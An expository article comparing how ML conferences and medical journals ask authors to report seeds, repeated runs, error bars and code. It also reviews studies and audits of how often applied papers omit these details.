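In the checklist for its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asks more directly about chance. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-technology conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version but changed the question on results.

| | NeurIPS, 2026 | AAAI, 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
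|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | No direct question | The number behind each reported result | Whether a score comes from one run, the best of several or an average |
| Seeds | No direct question | How the authors set them | Mentioned as one way to obtain error bars |
| Spread | Error bars or tests, fully defined | Measures of variation, and suitable significance tests | Error bars or other summary statistics |
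| Hyperparameters | Values and how the authors chose them | Number and range of values tried, rule for choosing, final values | Search method, best values, data used for tuning |
| Computing | Processor, memory, time, total | Processor, memory, operating system, software versions | Model size, hardware, total for all experiments |
| Code | Encouraged, but "no" is acceptable | Whether it is in an appendix and will become public | No direct question about releasing it |

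Under AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist*, authors must describe how they set random seeds in enough detail for others to replicate the results. The wording of this question has not changed since at least 2023.

ACL Rolling Review's question on results is probably the hardest to answer misleadingly, because a team that trained a model five times and published only the best score would have to say so. ACL's earlier *Reproducibility Checklist*, from 2021, went further and asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. ACL Rolling Review also asks authors to report abandoned hyperparameter searches. It asks for the model's validation score so that others can confirm a reproduction without using the test set.

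Both organisations also have firmer rules on enforcement. ACL Rolling Review requires authors who answer "yes" to name the section that contains the information, which makes a false answer easier to spot. It rejects submissions without review if they systematically lack such pointers or justifications. For its 2027 conference, AAAI instructs reviewers to judge reproducibility from the submitted material and to let that judgement contribute to the decision. They must disregard promises to release code after acceptance and assume that it will never appear. The 2026 AAAI checklist still included a question about whether authors would publish their code, and a promise was an acceptable answer.

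### Do checklists improve papers?

The largest study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four language-technology conferences in 2020 and 2021, including EMNLP 2021. Each checklist had 17 or 18 items, and authors answered "yes" 62.7% of the time. Fewer than half said they reported summary statistics, such as a mean with error bars, or linked to their code.

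Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were accepted more often. When they grouped submissions by number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between groups. Averaging over a group hides most of the differences between papers, so the 53% is not the share of reviewers' decisions that the checklist explains. For a typical single item, submissions that answered "yes" had an acceptance rate only 0.9 percentage points above the overall 39.4%.

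At EMNLP 2021, 238 submissions (7.3%) had "yes" for every checklist item, and their acceptance rate was 6.7 percentage points below the conference average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some submitters ticked every box just to get through the form. They also take the low rate as a sign that reviewers judged the papers and did not simply count ticks.

At two of the conferences, reviewers rated how reproducible each paper seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Papers with a link to code scored 0.30 points higher than papers without one, the largest difference for any item, but the two groups had almost the same acceptance rate. Papers that presented new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest and slightly lower reproducibility ratings, even when their authors described how they had collected the data.

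These findings do not show that filling in a checklist improves a paper. Careful researchers probably both report more and do better work. Reviewers could see the checklist answers when they rated reproducibility, so the answers may have partly shaped the ratings. Reviewers also based those ratings on reading the papers and did not have to rerun any experiments. The pattern is not consistent across fields either. Magnusson and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2019 in which a "yes" to nearly every question on experiments was associated with a lower acceptance rate than average.

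An earlier study counted which details were reported in 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, before the checklist existed. Eight of ten items were more common in the later checklists. But the later figures are based on authors' own answers, which tend to overstate what they provide. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they had supplied code for 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. If authors at the language conferences overstated to the same degree, the true figure for papers with a link to code would be about 33%, rather than the reported 45.9%. Answers also barely changed over the four conferences, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stopped.

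About 17% of reviewers found the language-technology checklist very useful, 60% somewhat useful and 23% not useful. At NeurIPS 2019, only 34% of reviewers called the checklist useful for evaluating a paper, though some of the rest may not have read the answers.

In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language model that gave authors feedback on their checklist answers before the deadline. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and the model compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. More than 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards found the tool useful, and a similar share intended to revise their paper or checklist. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said the feedback was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

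NeurIPS (2024) also compared successive versions of the checklist in 40 cases where authors used the tool twice. Authors changed at least one answer in 22 cases and rewrote at least one justification in 39, often more than doubling its length. The organisers do not claim that the tool caused these changes. The authors were volunteers, only 78 answered the later survey, and no comparison group revised without the tool. Longer justifications are also poor evidence of a better paper. In a separate test, the organisers found that rewriting the justifications could improve the tool's assessment without any change to the paper, so they advise against using it in place of human reviewers.

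A randomised trial could provide stronger evidence than any of these studies. NeurIPS, which already runs randomised experiments on its review process, could for example give the detailed instructions on error bars to a random half of authors and have independent readers compare what the two groups report.

### Recht's objection and the replies

Recht considers most of the statistical instructions pointless. He accepts the short question from 2021, because it is worth knowing whether a method's results are stable or vary wildly. But he asks why anyone should care whether authors who ran their code ten times accounted properly for a normal approximation. He writes that nobody has explained whether or why these rules improve the papers. He also points out that the organisers called the checklist experimental although it had no control group.

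Some tests of language models contain only a few dozen questions, and for these Recht would also rather read the answers than calculate an error bar. He thinks the big advances of the past 15 years came from researchers' intuition and owe little to statistical care. These views fit his January 2025 paper, *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (Recht, 2025), which describes statistical procedures as rules that institutions fix in advance to govern later decisions. He thinks such rules make sense for approving medicines but sees no comparable reason for them at a conference.

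Recht objects most to the fact that authors must explain their error bars but may keep their code private. He attributes this to the influence of companies, which supply many of the papers and want to protect their products. The organisers say only that releasing code may be impossible, but they accept "proprietary" as an excuse, which is consistent with his explanation. In a follow-up, *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) says the one mandate he would support is stronger norms of openness for code, data and models.

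Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, defends efforts to improve reporting because authors test a method in a few settings and then write as if it were generally superior. In the discussion below the post, she asks what would tone down these claims if more information about uncertainty is the wrong remedy. One reader answers that error bars make things worse, because they cover only random variation and make results look rigorous when the main faults lie elsewhere, such as in a benchmark that does not resemble real use. Hullman shares some of that worry but does not think it excuses authors from supporting their claims.

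The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) takes a position between them in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*. He dislikes the NeurIPS requirements as much as Recht does, and thinks the fixation on significance and error bars is a mistake. But he writes that "a stupid checklist is a sign of a stupid checklist", and does not see it as a reason to expect nothing from statistics.

Recht is right that the benefit is unproven, since the evidence so far consists of correlational studies and a trial with volunteers. Some of the instructions are still easy to defend. For example, readers can't interpret an error bar unless they know whether it shows the standard deviation or the standard error, and saying which takes half a sentence. Reading a model's answers is a good way to find out whether it can solve a certain problem at all, but it helps much less in deciding which of two models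 is better, because scores on small tests can vary widely between runs.

His case for code is stronger. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate highly cited studies and found that success correlated strongly with the availability of code and data. With the X-ray team's code and images, an outsider could also train A and B with as many new seeds as their computing budget allowed. But they couldn't tell from the code how many runs the team threw away, so a conference has reason to ask for both the code and the number of runs.

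### Answers that nobody verifies

A more basic complaint, made by Keita and Homan (2026) in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, is that a checklist records only what authors say about their work. Someone who invented every number in a paper could answer "yes" to every question. To show how hard fabrication is to detect, they print two fabricated tables of results and ask the reader to pick the real one.

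Keita and Homan want conferences to require a signed record of each experiment, and they have built a tool, K-Veritas, that produces one. The author adds a short command before the usual training command. During training, the tool records the scores the program prints and how hard the processors are working, and it calculates checksums of the code and the printed output. At the end, it condenses the whole record into one checksum. The data stay on the author's computer, and only this checksum goes to an outside service, which signs it with a key that the author never holds. If the author later changes a score, a seed or a single character of the output, the signature no longer matches.

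The count of runs is the most useful part for a reader worried about lucky seeds. The service registers each run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final record shows how many took place and how many the author kept. A signed record of B's run with seed 7 would confirm only that the 85.9% was real. If it also showed that the team had kept one run out of five, readers would know to ask about the other four.

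Keita and Homan acknowledge that the tool can't prevent every abuse. An author can do extra runs without it, or tamper with the operating system to feed it false readings. Anyone who stole the signing key could certify anything. The tool would also pass a badly designed experiment if its numbers were genuine, such as the X-ray study, which had the same patients in its training and test sets.

Keita and Homan answer six objections, several of which concern effort and fairness. They argue that typing one extra command takes little time, and that honest researchers gain because readers can trust their numbers more. Companies, they say, could disclose a minimum, such as final scores, software versions and seeds, and keep their hardware secret. Another objection is that determined cheats will still evade the requirement. They reply that faking a result now takes only a text editor, whereas faking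 a signed record would take real computation or a compromised machine. Some researchers prefer preregistration, in which authors commit to a plan before they see results. Keita and Homan consider it a useful addition, but it does not tie the published numbers to a run.

The objection they call serious is that a central signing service could gain too much power over what counts as legitimate science. They propose having several independent services and treating a signature as advice, so that reviewers could still accept a paper without one. This is hard to reconcile with the last stage of their plan, in which unsigned papers would be rejected without review or given extra scrutiny. They expect to reach that stage in three to eight years.

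The proposal comes from the tool's developers, who present no evidence that it reduces fabrication or improves papers. Fabrication may also be a smaller problem than other questionable practices. In a review of surveys that the developers cite, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, while up to a third admitted to other questionable practices. Counting runs would help with one of these, the selective reporting of good results. A conference could start by asking for the number of runs, as AAAI does.

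Simpler measures can also make false answers riskier. Magnusson and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklists and running studies in which people check the answers against the papers. They also recommend giving authors an extra week after the deadline to submit code and appendices. AAAI now allows three days. STAI-X, a venue with its own checklist for 2026, plans to check the reproducibility of accepted papers, but for now only for the figures and tables in the main text.

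## What scientific and medical journals ask authors to report

Conferences write their own checklists, but many medical journals point authors to reporting guidelines that other researchers have written, each for one kind of study. The guidelines for machine learning require authors to describe their data and model at length. Hardly any of them have an item on seeds or repeated training, so a team that trained its model only once could still follow nearly all of them.

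### How researchers make a guideline

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published five years after the project was announced in April 2019, documents each step of its development. A steering group of eight started with the 2015 TRIPOD guideline, which mainly covered regression, the traditional way of fitting a formula to data. The group then added items from other guidelines and from reviews of published papers, which brought the list to 65 candidate items.

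They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see the group's ratings, and rate them again. Participants rated each item on a scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". Items that at least 70% rated desirable or essential went through to the second round, and the developers dropped, merged or reworded the rest. The first round had 170 participants and the second 200, including statisticians, doctors, machine-learning researchers and journal editors. In July 2022, 28 people met online to discuss and vote on 17 items, most of them new or reworded. The final checklist has 27 items, many with several parts.

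An item on involving patients and the public got 69% in the second round, just below the 70% threshold. The steering group sent it to the meeting anyway, and it is now in the checklist.

Other developers have used shorter processes. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* (Klement and El Emam, 2023) presents CREMLS, a guideline built from existing ones. Its two developers rated 27 guidelines for quality, kept the best 17 and merged their contents into 37 items. Eleven board members of the journal *JMIR AI* commented on the draft, and one of the developers tried it on six of the journal's papers. *reforms* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a guideline for all sciences. Its 19 developers agreed among themselves on the guideline, whose name is now usually written REFORMS.

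These shorter routes are common. Few of the 27 guidelines that Klement and El Emam rated were based on a Delphi survey, and developers had pilot-tested fewer than half. A guideline described as a consensus may therefore reflect the views of 200 people or of a small group who already agreed on the problem.

### From a mention to a compulsory form

A journal can mention a reporting guideline in its instructions, recommend that authors follow it, or refuse to consider a paper without a completed checklist. Authors usually list the page where each checklist item appears, so an editor can quickly see what is missing.

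JMIR Publications, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* and related titles, recommends CREMLS. El Emam, Leung and colleagues (2024), who include both developers of CREMLS, announced the policy in an editorial, *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*. The publisher strongly advises authors to follow the checklist but doesn't require a completed copy. It does require completed forms for randomised trials and for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. El Emam and colleagues explain that authors may object to the extra work, so the publisher will assess the benefits and drawbacks before considering stricter rules.

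The evidence on whether forms improve papers is mixed. El Emam and colleagues cite research, including two randomised trials, which suggests that having reviewers use a checklist does not make papers more complete, though they still encourage reviewers to use CREMLS. Compulsory forms for authors look more promising. *Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024) cites research which found that compliance with reporting guidelines improved dramatically after one surgical journal began to require such forms for several kinds of medical study. That was only one journal, however, and the forms did not concern machine learning.

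### Which guideline fits which study

At least three guidelines could apply to the invented X-ray study. One, TRIPOD+AI, covers any model that estimates whether a patient has a condition or will develop one. Another, CLAIM, covers research on medical images. Its current version appears in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues, 2024), published after 72 panel members had completed two rounds of a Delphi survey.

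STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI-based test diagnoses a disease. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. An earlier protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explained that it was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without a guideline specific to AI, which made it hard to judge the quality of the studies or compare their results. TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM fits best if the X-ray team writes mainly about how it built classifier B, while STARD-AI is the closer match if the team measures how often a finished classifier's diagnoses are right.

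CREMLS would not fit the X-ray study, because it covers only structured data, such as tables of blood tests and diagnoses. It also excludes models that already influence patients' care. Klement and El Emam found that 23% of the articles in *JMIR AI* analysed structured data, while 35% analysed text and 11% images, so the publisher's recommended checklist covers only a minority of the journal's papers.

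REFORMS applies in any discipline where researchers use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with research meant to improve machine-learning methods, such as a typical NeurIPS paper. For example, a sociologist who measures how well a model predicts children's later lives has to say which children the claim is about, while someone who tests a new method on a standard dataset may make no claim about any population.

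Some journals have written their own instructions instead. Nature's *Machine Learning Checklist* is a three-page form for papers that use or develop machine-learning models. The journal *Research Synthesis Methods* has rules for papers that test whether AI can do parts of a systematic review, such as choosing which studies to include. Farotimi, Dunn and colleagues set out these rules in December 2025 in *Guidance for manuscript submissions testing the use of generative AI*.

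### What the documents ask for

The table compares the main items in six of these documents. "None" means that the document has no item on the subject.

| Document | Data | Model | Seeds | Repeated training | Uncertainty | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature's form | Sources, biases, cleaning, splitting method, steps against leakage | Design it is based on; whether there is a model card | None | Whether authors cross-validated the results | None | Which materials are available, such as source code, test data and instructions |
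| CREMLS, by Klement and El Emam | Patients, collection, preprocessing, quality, sample size, availability | Reason for the choice, tuning method, final hyperparameters | None | Number of cross-validation parts or bootstrap repetitions, if used | Statistical comparison, if authors compare models | None |
| *TRIPOD+AI statement* | Sources, dates, patients, missing data, sample size, how authors divided the data | Type, all building steps, enough detail for others to use it | None | Method of internal validation, which may be cross-validation | Confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Whether and how others can get it |
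| CLAIM, by Tejani and colleagues | Sources, exclusions, labels, split, whether sets are separate by patient or by image | Full structure, software versions, starting weights, hyperparameters | Distribution of random starting weights, but not the seed | Sensitivity to "initial conditions" | Standard deviations or confidence intervals, significance tests | Where to find it, preferably in a public repository |
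| REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues | Population, sources, missing data, links between training and test sets | All models trained, tuning, selection, baselines | None | Details of splits or cross-validation | Estimates and how authors calculated them | Exact version, instructions, script that produces all results |
| *Research Synthesis Methods*, by Farotimi and colleagues | All datasets, in public repositories | Version, settings, prompts | Every value, and where chance enters | None | A statement of uncertainties, but no particular measure | Complete code that others can run |

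The documents differ in how likely they are to expose the fault in the X-ray study, in which images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. CLAIM requires the team to state the level at which the sets are separate. The team would have to write "image", but the explanation of that item says that sets of medical images should generally be separate by patient. REFORMS is equally direct. It requires authors to explain how they dealt with links between the sets, and gives samples from the same patient as an example.

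If the team believed that a random split was enough to avoid leakage, it could enter "random" as its splitting method on Nature's form and tick "yes" to confirm that it chose the method for that purpose. TRIPOD+AI asks authors how they divided the data, and its glossary rules out any overlap in participants, but a team that skips the glossary might describe a split by image without noticing that images from one participant could end up in more than one set.

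The same team also calculated the average brightness from all 5,000 images, including the test images. Kapoor and colleagues ask authors to show that their preprocessing used only training data. CREMLS has a similar instruction for transformations that depend on the data, such as dividing patients at the median age, though an X-ray team would have no reason to consult it.

### Seeds, repeated training and error bars

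In the table, only Farotimi and colleagues require authors to report the random seeds themselves. Authors must give the seed value for every random step, including splitting the data, setting the initial weights, sampling and cross-validation. They must also describe where randomness occurs in the process. For a commercial model, they must also give the version and the dates on which they used it.

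These rules help others repeat a run, but they do not require authors to repeat it themselves. Farotimi and colleagues note that a generative model's output can vary by chance, and they ask authors to test different prompts, contexts and kinds of data. An author could meet this request with one run per condition, which would not show how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same.

CLAIM comes closest to a question on repeated training. Authors must describe the distribution from which the program drew random starting weights. Another item covers the model's "robustness or sensitivity" to assumptions or initial conditions. This item does not specify which conditions to vary, so the X-ray team could satisfy it by training B with several seeds and reporting the spread of results, or by slightly changing the brightness of the test images and reporting that B's answers stayed the same.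 CLAIM also has an item on how authors chose the final model from all those they trained. Like ACL Rolling Review's question on results, this would reveal whether a team had kept the best of several runs.

Nature's form has a yes-or-no question on cross-validation, which involves repeated training on different portions of the data. This is a reasonable priority, since Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data affects scores more than the initial weights do. But the form has no questions on the number of portions, the variation in scores between them, error bars or confidence intervals. A "yes" to the question on model cards adds little information about variation, because most cards leave that entry blank.

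Tejani et al., Kapoor et al. and TRIPOD+AI all call for a measure of uncertainty, but none requires it to include variation from training. The X-ray team could meet all three requirements, as it could the NeurIPS question on error bars, by training each classifier once and calculating an interval from its test images.

One likely reason for this gap is that TRIPOD+AI has its origins in regression, where fitting the same data again usually gives the same model. Another is that medical guidelines often cover one finished model that doctors might use, for which the interval calculated from the test images matters most. A lack of machine-learning expertise is an unlikely cause, since 72 of the 200 people in TRIPOD+AI's second survey round named AI or machine learning as one of their fields. Authors who claim that one method is better than another could answer AAAI's question about how many runs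 were used for each result.

Code is the other large gap. No item in CREMLS covers its release, and Klement and El Emam deliberately left out detailed technical requirements, such as how to organise code and record the computing environment. El Emam and colleagues still expect the checklist to improve reproducibility. Its thorough coverage of hyperparameters and preprocessing should help readers understand a study, but without the code, an outsider would have to rewrite the program to rerun the study.

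### DOME and the review process at GigaScience

DOME, a guideline for biology, takes its name from its four parts: data, optimisation, model and evaluation. More than 50 experts agreed on it through ELIXIR, the European infrastructure for life-science data. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. In Klement and El Emam's comparison, DOME covers five of the eight CREMLS items on data, including preprocessing and availability. It also covers hyperparameter tuning and tests on outside data, but only one of the ten items on the medical background of a study.

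Attafi, Clementel and colleagues (2024), in *DOME Registry*, describe an online system that lets a journal build the guideline into peer review:

1. The author answers the DOME questions in an online questionnaire and names the journal.
2. The system checks the author's identity, calculates a score and stores the answers privately.
3. Reviewers read the answers through a direct link.
4. The journal publishes the record, which receives a permanent identifier that the paper can cite.

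Once the record is public, only the journal can change it. GigaScience Press has adopted this process, according to *Integrating Machine Learning Standards in Disseminating Machine Learning Research*. The publisher wanted a general and partly automated approach because it publishes in many fields and reviewers had no consistent way to assess papers that use machine learning.

The DOME score is the number of valid answers divided by the number of questions. The software counts "No" like an empty field, so an author who honestly answers "No" about software availability could score lower than one who writes something vague. Attafi and colleagues call the score a rough approximation and plan to refine it. For now, the answers are much more useful to a reviewer than the score.

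Public records also let other researchers search and compare studies more easily than forms in supplementary files do. But the system depends on journals to supply the records. AIMe, a similar voluntary registry for biomedical AI, had only 35 entries when Attafi and colleagues described it.

### How many journals use them

Few imaging journals named a guideline for AI in their author instructions in 2023. *Meta-research on reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* examined the instructions of 98 radiology, nuclear medicine and medical imaging journals, downloaded in September of that year. All were in the top half of the field by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. The study counted any mention of a specific guideline as encouragement to use it.

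| Type of guideline | Journals that encouraged at least one | Journals that required a completed form |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to AI | 5 (5%) | 3 (3%) |
| For predictive models in general, including those for AI | 30 (31%) | 4 (4%) |
| For other kinds of study, such as clinical trials | 75 (77%) | 36 (37%) |

Three of the five journals in the first row named CLAIM. In the second row, 26 of the 30 named the original TRIPOD guideline, but only one, *Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, required the completed form. Most of these 30 journals were therefore already familiar with reporting guidelines but had not added one for AI. Only 16 of the 98 journals had published instructions for reviewers, and one of these, *European Radiology*, mentioned CLAIM.

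An earlier count, which the same researchers cite, found even less use. Of 117 imaging journals, two named CLAIM, and none named any of the nine other AI guidelines on the list. The two counts are hard to compare because the later one covered only higher-ranked journals and counted any AI guideline.

The figures date from September 2023, before the release of TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, the current version of CLAIM and JMIR's policy on CREMLS. Since TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 guideline, the 26 journals that named TRIPOD needed only to update their instructions to cover machine learning. The share is probably higher today, but a mention in the instructions is a weak measure because authors can ignore it. The researchers also left out journals' own checklists and general links to the EQUATOR Network's collection, so they may have missed some journals that ask about machine learning.

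### Describing materials or releasing them

Most of these guidelines tell authors what to describe, and readers have to trust that the description is accurate. Authors can satisfy TRIPOD+AI's item on code by stating that the code is not available to anyone outside the team. Nature's form has a box for pretrained models that are not accessible. Kapoor and colleagues argue that outsiders have great difficulty finding the exact source of an error when data and code are missing. The X-ray team could describe its split in detail and still have a bug in the program that made it.

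A promise to share materials later is less reliable than sharing them at publication. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers in biomedical and other journals whose authors had said they would share their data on request. People who asked for the data never got it for 1,669 of these papers (93%). In another study they cite, researchers asked for the data and code from 204 papers in *Science*, and only 44% of authors replied.

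Graded standards let a journal choose how much to demand. The Transparency and Openness Promotion standards, known as TOP, have three levels:

- **Level 1:** authors state whether the data and code are available and, if so, how to get them.
- **Level 2:** authors place them in a trusted repository by the time of publication.
- **Level 3:** before publication, the journal checks that they produce the reported results.

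TRIPOD+AI's items on data and code correspond roughly to level 1, and the rules of *Research Synthesis Methods* to level 2. Level 3 takes much more work. Two editors of a special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to confirm the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Few journals could do this for every paper, so level 2, which lets outsiders check a result they have reason to doubt, seems the most realistic minimum.

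The strongest objection to compulsory release comes from researchers whose data are confidential. The X-ray team's ethics board forbids sharing images outside the hospital, and a rule without exceptions would exclude most similar studies. *Research Synthesis Methods* can more easily require public data because systematic reviews mostly use published papers.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing synthetic data that imitate the real records. Researchers who studied racial bias in a health-care algorithm did this with a standard software package. With the X-ray team's code and some synthetic images, an outsider could run the whole program and discover that it splits the data by image. The outsider could not confirm the 85.9% score, because a model trained and tested on synthetic images would score differently.

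Releasing the trained model would let a second hospital test B on its own X-rays without seeing the original ones. TRIPOD+AI asks for enough detail about the model for others to make predictions for new patients, whether through a formula, the code or an online service. Outsiders still couldn't retrain A and B on the real images with new seeds, so when the data are confidential, the team has to measure and report how much results vary between seeds.

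## How often applied papers leave these details out

Most of the applied papers that researchers have audited come without code, and only a minority show how much the results vary between runs. The percentages depend heavily on which papers the researchers read and what they count as sharing code or showing variation.

*State of the Art: Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) was an early audit of AI research in general. It checked 400 papers from two large conferences, IJCAI and AAAI, for the details a reader would need about the method, the data and the experiment. No paper included all of them, and overall the papers included between 20% and 30% of the details in each group. Researchers have since used similar lists of details to audit applied fields.

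### Biodiversity and software engineering

*Evaluating the method reproducibility of deep learning models in biodiversity research* (Ahmed, Kommineni and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 papers published between 2015 and 2021. All apply deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to tasks such as counting whales in satellite images or recognising bat calls. The researchers took the first 100 results from Google Scholar and another 100 at random, then removed duplicates, papers they could not open and papers without experiments.

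Two of the researchers separately coded every paper on ten items, spending about 40 minutes per paper. Their first answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They then clarified the definitions until they agreed on every answer.

Nearly all the papers (96) described the model's architecture, and 77 gave basic hyperparameters. Only 50 shared their data and 30 their code. According to the paper-by-paper table in the appendix, 23 shared both and 43 shared neither. Data counted as shared only if it had a persistent identifier, such as a DOI, because the contents of an ordinary web page can change. Only 21 papers specified both the hardware and the software.

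Three papers passed the randomness check, which required their code to set a seed for the initial weights, the order of examples, augmentation, the data split and the graphics-processor library. A paper that seeded only four of the five failed. All three had published their code, and the 70 papers without published code had little chance of passing, so more than 3% of the teams probably used seeds in some way.

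The item on repeated training is more useful for judging a result. Authors had to train the model several times and report the average instead of the best score, and 29 papers met this requirement. (The results section gives 71, but the discussion and the appendix table both show that 71 papers did not meet it.) An average without a measure of spread was enough, so fewer than 29 may have reported how far the runs differed. Only two of the 29 also seeded everything.

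*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* covers 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. The audit team searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and drew records at random within each year until they had about 20 relevant papers per year. They estimate that the database holds about 1,585 such papers. After the whole team had practised on one paper together, two auditors read each paper and settled their disagreements.

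The 101 papers were sampled at random, so the results can be generalized to the wider field. Nineteen papers linked to the analysis code, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 28% for the field. Many more, 67, linked to the data, but 24 of these had at least one broken link by the time of the audit.

Eighty-three papers repeated some part of the experiment, usually by cross-validation, and so had several scores to summarise. Almost all reported a mean or median, but only 32 (39%) added a measure of spread such as a standard deviation or a boxplot. That number is slightly uncertain, because the audit's list of faults has 59 papers without a measure of spread, while these figures imply 51. The repetitions mostly varied the data split, so the 39% does not show how many papers tried several seeds. The auditors recommend reporting seeds but did not count how many papers do.

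Other faults in these papers would make an error bar nearly worthless. In 24 papers the authors did not test the model on unseen data, and in seven more the auditors could not tell whether they had. Of the 46 papers with significance tests, 18 did not correct for running many tests. The median number of tests was 24. If the methods were all equally good and the tests independent, 24 tests at the usual 5% level would have a 71% chance of producing at least one false positive.

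The auditors also scored each paper on 27 yes-or-no questions about whether a reader could identify, obtain and reuse its data, tools and results. The median score was about half the available marks. It was higher for journal papers (56%) than for conference papers (43%), perhaps because journal papers have more space. Two of the 101 papers contained garbled synonyms such as "arranging of deformities" for "analysis of defects", a common sign of text disguised to get past plagiarism checks. The auditors asked for retractions without success.

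### Heart disease, surgery, COVID-19 and cancer

The highest rate of seed reporting comes from cardiology. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (Ganeshan and Magesh, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of models that detect heart disease or predict its risk. In 40 of them (58%), the researchers fixed a random seed and reported doing so. Only 12 teams (17%) tested their model on data from other institutions, and eight (12%) released the code or the model. Fewer than half reported calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks.

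These counts are less trustworthy than those from biodiversity or software engineering. Ganeshan and Magesh describe how they searched for and selected studies, but not who coded them or how they settled doubtful cases. They say in one place that the studies date from 2012 to 2025 and in another that they excluded everything before 2015. They also report an AUC of 0.90 for a model in one table and 0.997 for the same model in another.

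Even if the 58% is accurate, readers can learn little from it about how much results vary between runs, because a study that used seed 42 counts the same whether it trained the model once or twenty times. A "yes" also doesn't guarantee that readers can find out which seed was used. In a table of seven leading models, Ganeshan and Magesh mark five as having a fixed seed but give the seed for only three.

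Reliable counts are scarce for surgical robots that learn by trial and error. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) reviewed 220 studies in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. Two reviewers extracted the data and a third resolved disagreements, but several of the percentages for common practices are the researchers' qualitative estimates. For instance, they estimate that about 65–70% of work is tested only in simulation, and state that this figure does not come from a statistical analysis. Such estimates show where specialists see gaps, but they can't be compared with counts from other fields. Shahid and colleagues advise at least five to ten independent training runs before comparing success rates.

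In other branches of medicine, auditors measure adherence, the share of a guideline's applicable items that a paper fully reports. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) checked 53 studies from 2020 to 2023 that predict how patients with COVID-19 will fare. It applied TRIPOD+AI to the 22 machine-learning studies and the 2015 TRIPOD guideline to the 31 that used traditional regression. One researcher coded all the papers, and a second independently coded a random 10%, with agreement above 90%.

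Average adherence to TRIPOD+AI was 28.4% for the machine-learning studies and 38.1% for the others. A paper got credit for an item only if it reported every applicable part. None of the 53 studies met the requirements for the abstract, and none fully justified its sample size. Only one of the 22 machine-learning papers described its model as completely as the guideline requires.

The ten-point gap between the two groups is hard to interpret because the checklists differ. The 2015 guideline has a single item on supplementary information, which Partheniadis and colleagues compared with several newer items, including those on the study protocol, data and code. The regression studies therefore score 74% on each of these, although nobody counted how many shared their code. The machine-learning studies scored 32% on the code item, which may also overstate sharing, since a statement that the code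 is unavailable counts too.

None of the 22 machine-learning studies met the TRIPOD+AI item on model performance. Partheniadis and colleagues describe this as a failure to report variability. The result shows that complete reporting is very rare, but some of the papers may have reported a confidence interval for all patients together and still failed, because the item also asks for intervals for key subgroups.

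The 53 teams could not have followed TRIPOD+AI, which appeared in April 2024. They could have followed the 2015 guideline, but only 16 said they had, and seven supplied a completed checklist. Partheniadis and colleagues cite earlier reviews that also found low adherence to the 2015 guideline, with a median of 41% for machine-learning models in cancer and 46% for prediction models in obstetrics.

### Claims of a better method at MICCAI 2023

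Adherence rates show which details papers omit, but not whether the papers' conclusions depend on those details. Christodoulou and colleagues examined both questions in papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. They searched all 730 accepted papers for the words "classification" and "segmentation" and kept the 347 in which one of these was the main task. Of these, 126 were on classification and 221 on segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour in an image. Pairs of researchers extracted the details independently, and two others resolved disagreements.

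More than 80% of the papers claimed that the new method outperformed earlier ones, usually with its score in bold type. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this claim with a significance test. More than half gave no measure of uncertainty at all. When authors gave a standard deviation, they usually calculated it across cross-validation folds or different training set-ups, or left the method unclear. Only five papers, all on segmentation, gave the standard deviation over the cases in a separate test set, which shows how much a score depends on those cases.

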